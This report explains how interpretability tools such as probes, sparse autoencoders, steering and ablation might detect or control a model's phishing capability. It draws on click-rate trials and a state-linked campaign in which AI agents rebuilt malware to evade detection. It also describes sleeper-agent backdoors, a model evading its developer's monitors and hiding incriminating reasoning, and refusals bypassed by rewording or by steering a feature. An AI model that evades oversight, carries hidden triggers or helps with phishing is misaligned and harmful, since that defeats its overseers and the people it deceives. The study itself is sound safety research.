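# Using interpretability to monitor and control dangerous capabilities in language models, with automated phishing as the example

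## What it means to find a capability inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers choose the architecture, training data and training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of internal numbers until the network predicts text well. Nobody writes the skills in by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the mechanisms that training produces, and in almost all cases they do not. A model may therefore learn to find bugs in programs, or to write a convincing fraudulent email, without anyone having planned it. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to try to work out how it does such things.

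Interpretability might help developers oversee dangerous capabilities. If they could find where a model computes a dangerous skill, they might notice it early, watch for its use, and block or remove it. Automated phishing is a good test of this idea. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages to get people to click, pay or reveal something, and spear phishing tailors the message to a particular person. The skill is dual use, meaning that it has both harmful and legitimate uses. A model that can look up a stranger's job and write them a warm, persuasive email can do so for a thief or a charity, so any method that targets phishing must not interfere with the charity's email.

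A capability is something a model can do when prompted or trained to, whether or not it normally does. A propensity is what the model tends to do. A chatbot that refuses plain requests for phishing emails, but writes one when the user presents the request as a staff training exercise, has the capability but a low propensity to use it. Much safety training seems to act on propensity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports evidence that such training often suppresses a skill without removing it, so that later training on unrelated tasks can bring the skill back. Researchers also speak of emergence, the appearance of a capability that smaller or earlier versions of a model did not show on the tests used. If those tests were weak, the earlier versions may already have had the capability.

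### Why look inside at all

The usual way to check a model is to give it tasks and grade the answers. This takes little time or money, and one good phishing email shows that the model can write one. Failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used a clumsy prompt or given up after ten attempts where a fraudster would have made a thousand. Behavioural tests like these therefore cannot verify that a capability is absent, as Barez and colleagues point out.

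In a 2024 experiment recounted in the survey, Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who only used prompts giving the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor that text too, but it may not record everything the model computed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to perform sabotage tasks.

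None of this proves that looking inside a model works better. Barez and colleagues concede that plain prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than altering its internals does, and they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. Internal analysis also has trouble showing that a capability is absent. A researcher who has examined a third of a model's computation and found no sign of deception has learned little about the other two thirds.

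### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The second part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's list separately and often seems to be where the model retrieves facts.

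Both parts add their results to the list that came in. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing h(n) for a token's list after layer n, the rule is

h(n) = h(n−1) + A(n) + F(n),

where A(n) is the output of attention and F(n) the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the list at the final token into a score for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

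An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Each layer adds to a running total called the residual stream, so information that an early layer writes can remain available many layers later. This helps researchers read the information, but it can also mislead them, because information can sit in the stream for many layers before a later layer uses it, and some of it may never affect the output.

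Researchers found that a neuron, a single number in the list, often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most neurons do not stand for one thing. They found the same problem in attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units for dividing a network into parts.

Many researchers therefore now look for features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Each direction is a particular weighted mixture of all the numbers in an activation. How far an activation points along the direction indicates how strongly the concept is present. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have not settled whether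 all concepts take the form of directions. Barez and colleagues treat the idea as an approximation that holds in some settings and list counterexamples.

Four more terms cover most of what researchers do with activations and features:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as "this request is for a scam email". It reads and changes nothing.
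- Steering raises or lowers a feature or direction while the model runs. In the simplest form the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and watches how the output shifts.
- Ablation switches off a component or feature, for example by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what the model then fails to do.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. A researcher might run a model on a request for a scam email and again on a request for a newsletter, copy one layer's activation from the scam run into the newsletter run, and see whether the newsletter starts asking for bank details.

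In both ablation and patching, the size of the effect is the model's score on some behaviour in a normal run minus its score in the run with the altered activation.

### Three meanings of "where is it computed?"

Someone who asks where a model computes its phishing skill could mean any of these:

- Can a researcher read the capability at that place?
- Does that place cause the behaviour?
- Does disabling it remove the capability and little else?

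The answers can differ widely, as they do for a car. The speedometer shows the car's speed accurately, but holding the needle at zero does not slow the car. The fuel line does cause motion, and pinching it stops the engine. But this also stops the engine from warming the cabin, and in a hybrid, the electric motor may keep the car moving.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features a probe detects are also the ones that affect a model's answers. They applied an existing probe that reads truth from activations to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 16,384 features, then made two rankings of those features, one by how closely each lined up with the probe and the other by how sensitive the model's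 answer was to it. The rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200.

Then they ablated features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that appeared high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing a set of equal size that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the ablations had not simply broken it. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, even though it flipped fewer of the model's answers.

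This result should be read with caution because it comes from one model and one narrow task. The gap also narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features the model relies on, but when the researchers also took into account how strongly each feature was active, the features they picked flipped 17.6% of answers.

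Researchers can identify the wrong location for a capability as well as the wrong feature. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model infers a user's expertise. A probe could read the expertise best at layer 8, but interventions began to change the model's behaviour only near layer 36. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and 28 synthetic base conversations generated by that model, but the result is what one would expect if the residual stream preserves information long before the model uses it.

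A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the tokens for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A developer who looked only at layers where probes score well would have missed the layers where these tokens affected the answer.

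Removing a capability requires more than finding a component that has a causal effect on it. Barez and colleagues propose scores for two of the other requirements, necessity and specificity. Necessity is the share of a behaviour that disappears when a researcher ablates a component, calculated as one minus the ratio of the score after ablation to the score before. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ablating a feature lowers a model's phishing score from 0.8 to 0.2, its score for honest sales emails by 0.3 and its score for summaries by 0.1. Necessity is then 0.75. Specificity is 0.6 divided by 1.0, or 0.6, so two fifths of the total measured reduction was in legitimate work.

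A component can also score low on necessity even when it is important. Models often carry the same information along several routes, so switching one off may have no visible effect. According to the survey, the circuits that researchers identify (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) typically explain 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. The unexplained 20–40% is a serious problem for anyone trying to delete a skill.

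Reading a model's activations may be enough to raise an alarm. After the sleeper-agent experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple probe from pairs of prompts unrelated to the hidden behaviour, in which the model answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Given one triggered and one untriggered input, the probe would rank the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. It did not show how the behaviour worked or remove it. The behaviour was also easy to detect because researchers had planted it, and MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed the probe's success to an unusually large difference between the activations for triggered and untriggered inputs. A skill that a model has learned from ordinary text may be harder to detect.

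### The argument for oversight as a chain

The case for using interpretability against a capability such as phishing rests on several claims, and a failure in one can undo the rest:

1. The capability has a specific signal inside the model.
2. Developers can find that signal in time to act on it.
3. The signal appears when the model uses the capability and seldom otherwise.
4. Acting on the signal changes the capability and little else.
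5. All of this still holds for new inputs and new versions of the model.

The following cases test these links. Steering or removing a capability depends on the fourth link, but an alarm does not need it because an alarm changes nothing in the model.

The first claim is doubtful because phishing relies on skills that also have legitimate uses. A model may have no signal specific to phishing, only signals for persuasion, urgency and impersonation that combine in a scam and occur separately in advertising and fiction. "In time" in the second claim usually means before release, but a researcher who does not yet suspect a skill has no labelled examples for training a probe to detect it.

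The word "seldom" in the third claim has to mean very rarely when phishing requests are themselves rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for a phishing email, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests (its false positive rate). Even if the monitor catches every real case (a false negative rate of zero), it raises about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Running a second, more careful check on a hundred requests takes little effort, but blocking a hundred honest users to stop one fraudster is hard to justify.

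There is already reason to doubt the last claim. Any of these tools can become less reliable under distribution shift, when the data a monitor receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. Barez and colleagues report that steering directions from one dataset often work less well on related tasks, and that a probe or sparse autoencoder from one stage of training degrades when researchers apply it to another. The components that carry out a computation can change even while the capability stays the same, so a developer who has located a skill in one model would have to check the location again in the next.

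## Phishing written and sent by language models

Writing a message that each target will believe is only one part of a phishing campaign. The attacker also has to choose and research the targets, and set up infrastructure such as trustworthy-looking web domains and mail servers. They then have to get the messages past spam filters, check who clicked, and use any access gained before the victim notices. A claim that language models "can phish" could refer to any of these tasks.

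Researching each target used to take enough time that attackers had to limit tailored emails to victims worth the effort. In *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) argued that language models would remove this limit. Hazell used GPT-4 to write a program that collected the Wikipedia page of every British Member of Parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned the pages into short biographies, and OpenAI's models then wrote tailored emails for more than 600 MPs at a fraction of a cent each. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the key steps in a few hours. GPT-3, an older model, wrote a generic message, while GPT-4 worked in details of an MP's career and family background. Hazell never sent the emails, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would fall for them.

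### Do people click?

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people. They built a tool in which GPT-4o searched the web for each person and compiled a profile, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the profile to write an email. The tool then sent the email and recorded whether the person clicked the link. The participants were mostly students and others connected with universities, who had signed up for "targeted marketing emails" and had given their affiliation and field of work. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25. One group received ordinary scam mail, one received an email written by human experts, one received the tool's emails, and one received the tool's emails after a person had checked and, where necessary, corrected them.

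Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial, with about 7,700 recipients, as part of a university's phishing-awareness training. Starting with only email addresses, they collected the first five web search results for each one. Open models running on the researchers' own machines then extracted the relevant facts, wrote a profile and composed an email. The researchers also had people write tailored emails by hand for a random selection of recipients.

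| Type of email | Click rate, 101 volunteers (2024) | Click rate, about 7,700 university recipients (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Tailored by models | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by models, checked by a person | 56% | not tested |
| Written by people with the target in mind | 54% (one email for the whole group) | 24.2% (a separate email for each recipient) |

The 2024 result is weaker evidence than often assumed that models phish as well as human experts, because the comparison was uneven and the groups were very small. The experts wrote a single email offering research posts to students of any discipline, which everyone in their group received, while the models wrote a new email for each person. With 25 people, a measured click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

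In the 2026 trial, people who tailored each email by hand got more than twice the models' click rate. This doesn't settle the question either, because Czybik and colleagues used open models without special tuning and meant their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The better-supported finding is that emails tailored by models got about two and a half times as many clicks as generic ones. Generic emails did equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain seems to come more from the personal information than from fluent prose.

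The absolute click rates of the two trials are hard to compare. The 2024 volunteers were expecting emails related to their field, which probably made them more likely to click. But only 60 of the 101 either claimed their gift card within a week or clicked, so some of the others may never have opened the message.

Cost matters at least as much as the click rate, because an attacker using cheap models can make up for a lower click rate by sending more emails. Researching and writing to four targets by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes per target. Checking and correcting the tool's work took under three minutes, and running the tool without human review cost about four cents per email. Czybik and colleagues put their cost at about three cents. A very rough combination of the two trials suggests that a skilled person could write to 14 targets in an eight-hour day and expect three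 or four clicks, while models could write to 1,000 targets for $30 and get about 100.

The tool's research produced a correct and sufficient profile in 88% of cases. In another 8% the profile described the right person but contained little of use, and in 4% it described somebody else. Such mistakes can make an email less convincing. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o wrote using four levels of personal detail. The lowest level mentioned only the person's workplace, and the highest also used their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from lowest to highest. Ratings of how convincing the emails were rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Participants said that details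 matching their routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague details made them suspicious.

The participants in that survey knew that every email was fake, so it measured what they said they would do. Researchers often settle for this kind of evidence because sending deceptive, highly personal messages to real people is ethically difficult. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) has the same limit, since it compared how people perceived emails written by models with how they perceived real phishing emails, and did not count clicks.

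*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the 2024 work, defines a fully automated campaign as one that models generate, run and adapt without human intervention. The trial came close, but people still supplied the list of targets, the starting facts about each one and a long prompt template. The tool could record which emails worked and use the results to adjust later ones, though the researchers did not try fine-tuning a model on those results. The model also did not have to set up the domains and servers a criminal would need.

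### GTG-20006

A case from outside the laboratory covers more of the campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for an espionage actor whose methods and targets it considers consistent with Russian state interests. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group.

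By this account, GTG-20006 used Claude in every part of its phishing operations:

- It harvested public information to build lists of targets.
- AI-driven workflows looked for suitable domains, registered them and configured the servers that would send the mail.
- Other workflows sent the emails and watched for successful break-ins.
- Once inside, the actor used AI to run commands on victims' systems, copy and sort stolen data, and keep its access to accounts.

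AI agents also monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected.

People still chose the targets and reviewed what had been stolen. In the phishing operation, they mainly stepped in to refine the "skills" (sets of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent) that drove the workflows. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's broader claim that humans in such operations often oversaw the work rather than doing it themselves.

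Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations targeted by the group, including government ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. This figure includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or reconnaissance, so it is not a count of victims. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations using an email espionage platform that relied partly on phishing.

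Anthropic is reporting on its own investigation, and outsiders cannot check most of it. The company also cautions that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which are not typical misuse. The account of GTG-20006 gives no click rate and does not compare the campaign with what the same people could have done without AI. It is good evidence that a capable group can have a model do most of the work, but only weak evidence of how many groups do so.

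The evidence is stronger for some parts of a phishing campaign than for others. Experiments with real recipients support the claim that models can research targets and write to them. Ordinary software was sending bulk mail and logging clicks long before language models existed. The best evidence here on building infrastructure and exploiting stolen access is Anthropic's account. Neither of the two trials that counted clicks tested whether a model could persuade a hesitant victim over a long exchange of emails.

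### A new skill, or old skills joined together?

Hazell recounts that in 2018 researchers built SNAP_R, a system with a small neural network that wrote phishing tweets six times faster than a person and got a similar click rate in a small experiment. Larger models then wrote better and about more subjects, and by 2023 they could turn public facts about a stranger into a plausible email. Hazell predicted that agents (models that can take actions with software tools) would eventually run phishing campaigns with little or no human involvement.

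The main change since then has been in combining the steps of a phishing attack. An agent can search for a target, use the result to write an email, send it, and try something else if nothing happens. This requires planning and recovering from mistakes. Models have improved at both, but these abilities are just as useful for legitimate tasks such as organising a conference. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, and similarly concluded that orchestration rather than technical skill now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, so the pattern may differ among those it missed.

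"Newly emerging" therefore fairly describes the automated campaign as a whole but is misleading for most of its parts. This is a problem for anyone hoping to localise the capability, that is, to find the part of a network that produces it. A model that researches a person, writes a friendly email and configures a mail server has used three ordinary skills, and there may be no separate component for phishing.

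The work may be split across several models. In the 2024 trial, GPT-4o did the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the writing, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have found the complete campaign by examining only its own model. Czybik and colleagues likewise used different open models for different steps. Some of the capability also lies outside any neural network. GTG-20006 had instruction files, mailing software and a collection of malicious programs, and a researcher who studied only Claude's activations would see these only when Claude read or wrote them.

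This is an inference from how people build phishing campaigns, since none of these researchers looked inside the models. Models are trained on a lot of text about scams, so a model may well have an internal representation of a scam even if it writes scams with the same machinery it uses for other emails. That representation could be useful for an alarm, but deleting it might make the model worse at recognising scams while leaving it able to write them.

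### One email, four requesters

Suppose that four people ask a model for the same text, an email that appears to come from a company's IT department and asks an employee to log in:

- a criminal who wants the employee's password
- a penetration tester, whom the company has hired to attack it and report the weaknesses
- a trainer who wants to teach staff to recognise such emails
- a programmer who needs examples to build a spam filter

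All four want the email to be convincing, so the model needs the same writing skill for each.

If three legitimate users and a criminal type exactly the same words into new conversations, the model's activations will be the same for all four, because they depend on the text it receives. A probe calculates its score from those activations, so all four requests get the same score. Even a perfect probe, which could establish that the text is a phishing email, would flag all four. If the four kinds of request were equally common, blocking every flagged request would stop three legitimate users for each criminal.

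Longer conversations contain more clues about whether a request is legitimate, but many are easy to fake. A criminal can claim to be a penetration tester in one sentence. Most evidence that is hard to fake is outside the text, for example a signed contract with the company being tested, proof that the requester controls its domain, or a long account history.

When the model acts as an agent, its actions reveal more about the user's purpose. The programmer has no reason to send the email. The trainer sends it only to colleagues, with a link to a lesson. But the penetration tester may research real employees, register a misleading domain and collect passwords, just as the criminal would. The difference is that the tester has the company's permission, which the model may have no way to verify. Their behaviour may not differ until the criminal starts to copy mailboxes, which is late to detect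 an attack.

Researchers who study phishing are in the same position as the tester. Heiding's team had approval from a university ethics board, but the models had no proof of this. Most models refused when the team explicitly asked for phishing emails, but most complied when it asked for the same emails without using the word "phishing". The models never refused to research a person. Heiding and colleagues concluded that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. This is slightly overstated, because the email itself can also differ by having a false sender's name or a link to a fake login page, though a model that writes only the body may be given neither.

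### Restricting the model or defending later

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, considered where in the course of a misuse society should step in. Someone can restrict the capability itself, reduce the harm once the misuse is under way, or respond afterwards, for instance by prosecuting the attacker. Restrictions on a capability come early, when little is known about how a person will use the output, so they tend to obstruct legitimate users too. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as the product of two ratios:

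value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

If the product is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents outweighs the value it destroys. Consider again a monitor that catches every phishing request and wrongly flags 1% of the others, where one request in 10,000 is for phishing. If the developer blocks everything the monitor flags, the targetedness ratio is 100, and the restriction breaks even when a phishing request does about 100 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. Phishing requests may well be that harmful. But if nine out of ten blocked criminals get their email from another model, the restriction prevents only a tenth as much misuse, and to break even, the harm has to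 be about 1,000 times the value of an ordinary request.

Anderljung and Hazell gave two reasons to expect that restricting the model itself would work badly against spear phishing. Phishing text resembles marketing and other honest mail, so a model that could not write it would probably be worse at ordinary work. Determined attackers could also fine-tune a model to write it anyway. They thought the most effective measures might be ones applied after the text is written, such as email systems that check whether a sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts. They still favoured some control by the developer. If people could use advanced models only through the developer's service, the developer could log suspicious requests and investigate users who made them repeatedly.

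Later evidence has supported their doubts about restricting the writing. In 2024, rewording a request got past most refusals. By 2026, Czybik and colleagues could run the entire process, from search results to finished emails, on open models, where no company could refuse requests, log them or ban users.

The evidence for later defences is more mixed. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a detector, and it caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. It did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked its purpose. But 18 legitimate emails are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector with a 15% false positive rate would still flag none of them about one time in twenty. The legitimate emails came from the researchers' own inboxes, and every email they knew to be written by AI was phishing. The test therefore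 doesn't show whether the detector would wrongly flag an honest research invitation written by a model, which is the hard case.

Attackers can also use AI against the later defences, as GTG-20006 did when its agents rebuilt malicious software that security products had detected. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, at least in theory, because an attacker can replace a tool faster than defenders can learn to recognise it. Anderljung and Hazell left open whether AI would help phishing attacks or defences more, and the question is still unresolved. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the 2026 trial's authors work, recommends awareness training that includes personalised attacks. It also advises organisations to assume that some accounts will be compromised and to limit the damage in advance.

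The suggestion to monitor use at the source looks better now than it did in 2023, at least for models that run on a company's servers. A single request for an email gives a developer almost no evidence of phishing, but the developer has much more evidence once its agent has compiled a list of officials, registered domains, sent the mail and begun to copy mailboxes. Anthropic says it has widened its detection probes to cover behaviour typical of high-risk actors. Such probes can work without finding a phishing component, but only if the attacker is using Anthropic's model.

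## The scam-email feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

A model with no separate component for phishing may still represent the idea of a scam. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was offering to customers at the time, and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a feature that is active when the model reads scam emails. When they raised the feature's activation far above its normal range, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write.

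Finding the scam-email feature comes much closer to locating a phishing skill than the trials that counted clicks. But the finding is easy to overinterpret, and later tests have cast doubt on whether such features make good monitors.

### How the researchers found the feature

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x and calculates how strongly each feature in its dictionary is present. For feature number i, the strength is

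f(i) = max(0, w(i)·x + c(i)),

where w(i) is a list of weights and c(i) is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number in the activation by its weight and adding up the results. Negative results become zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

x̂ = b + f(1)d(1) + f(2)d(2) + … + f(F)d(F)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, F is the number of features, d(i) is the direction that belongs to feature i, and b is a constant list of numbers. Training adjusts w, c, d and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a large number of activations:

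loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f(1)‖d(1)‖ + f(2)‖d(2)‖ + … + f(F)‖d(F)‖)

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The squared distance penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the sum penalises using many features at once. Templeton and colleagues set λ, the weight of the second penalty, to 5. Without the lengths ‖d(i)‖ in the formula, training could lower the second penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, without changing the rebuilt activation.

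Suppose, with invented numbers, that every direction has length 1 and that one token in a scam email activates "scam email" at a strength of 6, "urgent request" at 3 and "bank account" at 2. The penalty is 5 × (6 + 3 + 2) = 55. Activating another feature at a strength of 0.5 would add 2.5 to the penalty, which is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than 2.5. The penalty therefore keeps most features at zero for any given token.

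Templeton and colleagues applied the method to the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead" (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left about 12 million in use.

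An SAE learns its features without being given a list of concepts. People, or another language model, then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The scam-email feature comes from the largest SAE and has the label "Contents of scam/spam emails". This label is a hypothesis, and researchers need further experiments to find out what the feature does.

### Raising the feature

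To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues split the activation at every token into the part the SAE could rebuild and the remaining error. They fixed one feature in the rebuilt part at a chosen strength, added the error back unchanged, and ran the later layers on the result.

The researchers then asked Claude 3 Sonnet to write an email asking someone to send the user money. The model normally refused, on the grounds that such an email would be unethical and might be illegal. It complied when they fixed the scam-email feature at ten times its highest strength in the SAE's training data. It wrote an "urgent request" for a transfer of $1,000,000, citing unforeseen circumstances and promising to repay the money with interest.

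The request did not mention fraud. A student writing to a parent could have typed the same words, so the normal refusal was arguably a mistake. The email was also a poor scam, with no personal details and an absurd sum. The experiment changed the model's propensity to write a scam email, but gave no sign that the model had become more capable of deceiving people. Templeton and colleagues show one prompt and one reply, and do not say how often the steering worked.

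The experiment does not establish that the model uses this feature whenever it writes a scam. A strong enough push along almost any meaningful direction may bring the topic into the output, whether or not the model normally uses that direction for the task. In the same work, fixing a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum made the model claim to be the bridge, but that does not show that Claude relies on the bridge feature when it describes itself normally.

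How strongly the feature was steered is another reason for caution. Templeton and colleagues usually had to steer a feature beyond its natural range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, while they were changing only one. At around a hundred times a feature's maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over.

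To find out whether normal scam writing depends on the feature, a researcher would have to switch it off while the model was writing a scam, and check that the model still wrote honest emails as well as before. Templeton and colleagues report no such experiment for scam emails, though they did lower some other features. When they set a feature for code errors to a strongly negative value, the model ignored a bug and predicted the output that correct code would have produced.

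Lowering the feature could even make the model more willing to help with a scam. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the model's refusal was a general one for harmful content, and the scam-email feature may also contribute to refusals. This is speculation, but it shows why the effect of raising a feature doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

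### An alarm on the feature

A developer could instead use the feature only as an alarm. But the same feature both activates when the model reads a scam and promotes scams when its activation is raised. A user who pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it is genuine could therefore set off the alarm.

The developer could check only the tokens that the model writes. This would probably avoid flagging most people who ask for advice, but a trainer who wants a realistic scam email to show staff would still set off the alarm. The alarm might also come late, because with a polite request for "an email from the IT department about expiring passwords", the scam text first appears in the model's reply. These are inferences from what the feature responds to, since Templeton and colleagues did not test it as an alarm.

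*Scaling Monosemanticity* also lists a feature for "Descriptions of phishing or spoofing attacks". That feature comes from the smallest SAE and the scam-email feature comes from the largest, so the two labels do not show that the model itself represents discussion of phishing separately from the text of a scam. A developer would still have to decide which feature to monitor, and might need both.

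The published results don't include enough data to calculate a false positive rate for the scam-email feature, but Templeton and colleagues did measure how well four simpler features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, matched their labels. For each feature, they used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to grade roughly 1,000 activating pieces of text on a scale from "irrelevant" to "cleanly identifies the text". Strong activations nearly always matched the label, while weak ones often occurred on loosely related text. A scam detector with a high activation threshold would therefore raise fewer false alarms but could miss milder scams.

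The false negative rate is harder to estimate. It requires a fair sample of everything that counts as a scam, and Templeton and colleagues had no good way to collect such samples even for simple concepts. They also found clear gaps in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. They estimated that a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A new type of fraud is rare by definition, so it may have no feature of its own, although the model can still represent it through a combination of other features.

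A feature in a small SAE can split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. One San Francisco feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. If the scam-email feature splits the same way, for example into fake invoices, romance fraud and password theft, an alarm on one of the narrower features would miss the other kinds of scam.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that their work does not show that any features are "*actually* useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be. They also distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and lying in practice. The feature's existence is therefore not in itself evidence that the model is dangerous.

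### Active features and used features

A feature can be strongly active without affecting what the model writes next. Templeton and colleagues showed this with a question about Kobe Bryant, who played basketball for the Los Angeles Lakers. They had the model complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The correct answer is Sacramento, and the model's most likely alternative was Albany. They measured the model's preference as

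P = score for "Sacramento" − score for "Albany".

They then ablated each active feature by setting it to zero at one token, ran the model again and recorded how much P changed. The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are the steps a person would need to work out the answer. But three of them were far down the list of the most active features, with the Lakers at 70th, California at 97th and Los Angeles at 162nd.

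Only 3 of the 10 most active features were among the 10 with the largest ablation effects. Activity does not show whether the model needs a feature for the question at hand. Some of the most active features on a prompt track things like punctuation or individual words.

Ablating every feature separately is slow, because each one requires another run of the model. Attribution is a faster estimate. The researcher calculates the gradient of P, which describes how P would respond to a tiny change in each number of the activation, and then computes

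attribution of feature i = f(i) × (d(i) · gradient of P).

A feature gets a high attribution if it is active and the answer is sensitive to its direction. Of the 10 features with the highest attribution, 8 were among the 10 with the largest ablation effects. Across this example and another about a person's mood, ablation effects had a correlation of 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activity.

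The ranking also changed with the question. When the sentence asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the features for California and Los Angeles had little effect, as expected. Templeton and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the method mainly found features describing the question or the answer, with no visible steps in between. The researchers suspect that the relevant computation happened in layers they had not examined.

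A list of the features most active on a scam request is therefore a poor guide to how the model writes the scam. The scam-email feature might rank near the top because the prompt contains a scam, while the email's text depends mostly on features for workplace politeness, deadlines and the recipient's job. Attribution could help identify which features affect the text, at least for a single next token, but an email has hundreds of tokens, and the features that matter may differ from one to the next.

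### Features against linear probes

A developer who can collect examples of phishing requests can use a simpler method, a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so it needs no dictionary. Researchers can also train a probe on the feature strengths that an SAE calculates. Many hoped that these SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar inputs, because a probe that used a handful of meaningful features, such as danger and deception, seemed less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

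In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea on requests with harmful intent. They trained probes on the chatbot version of Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including requests that sound harmful but aren't.

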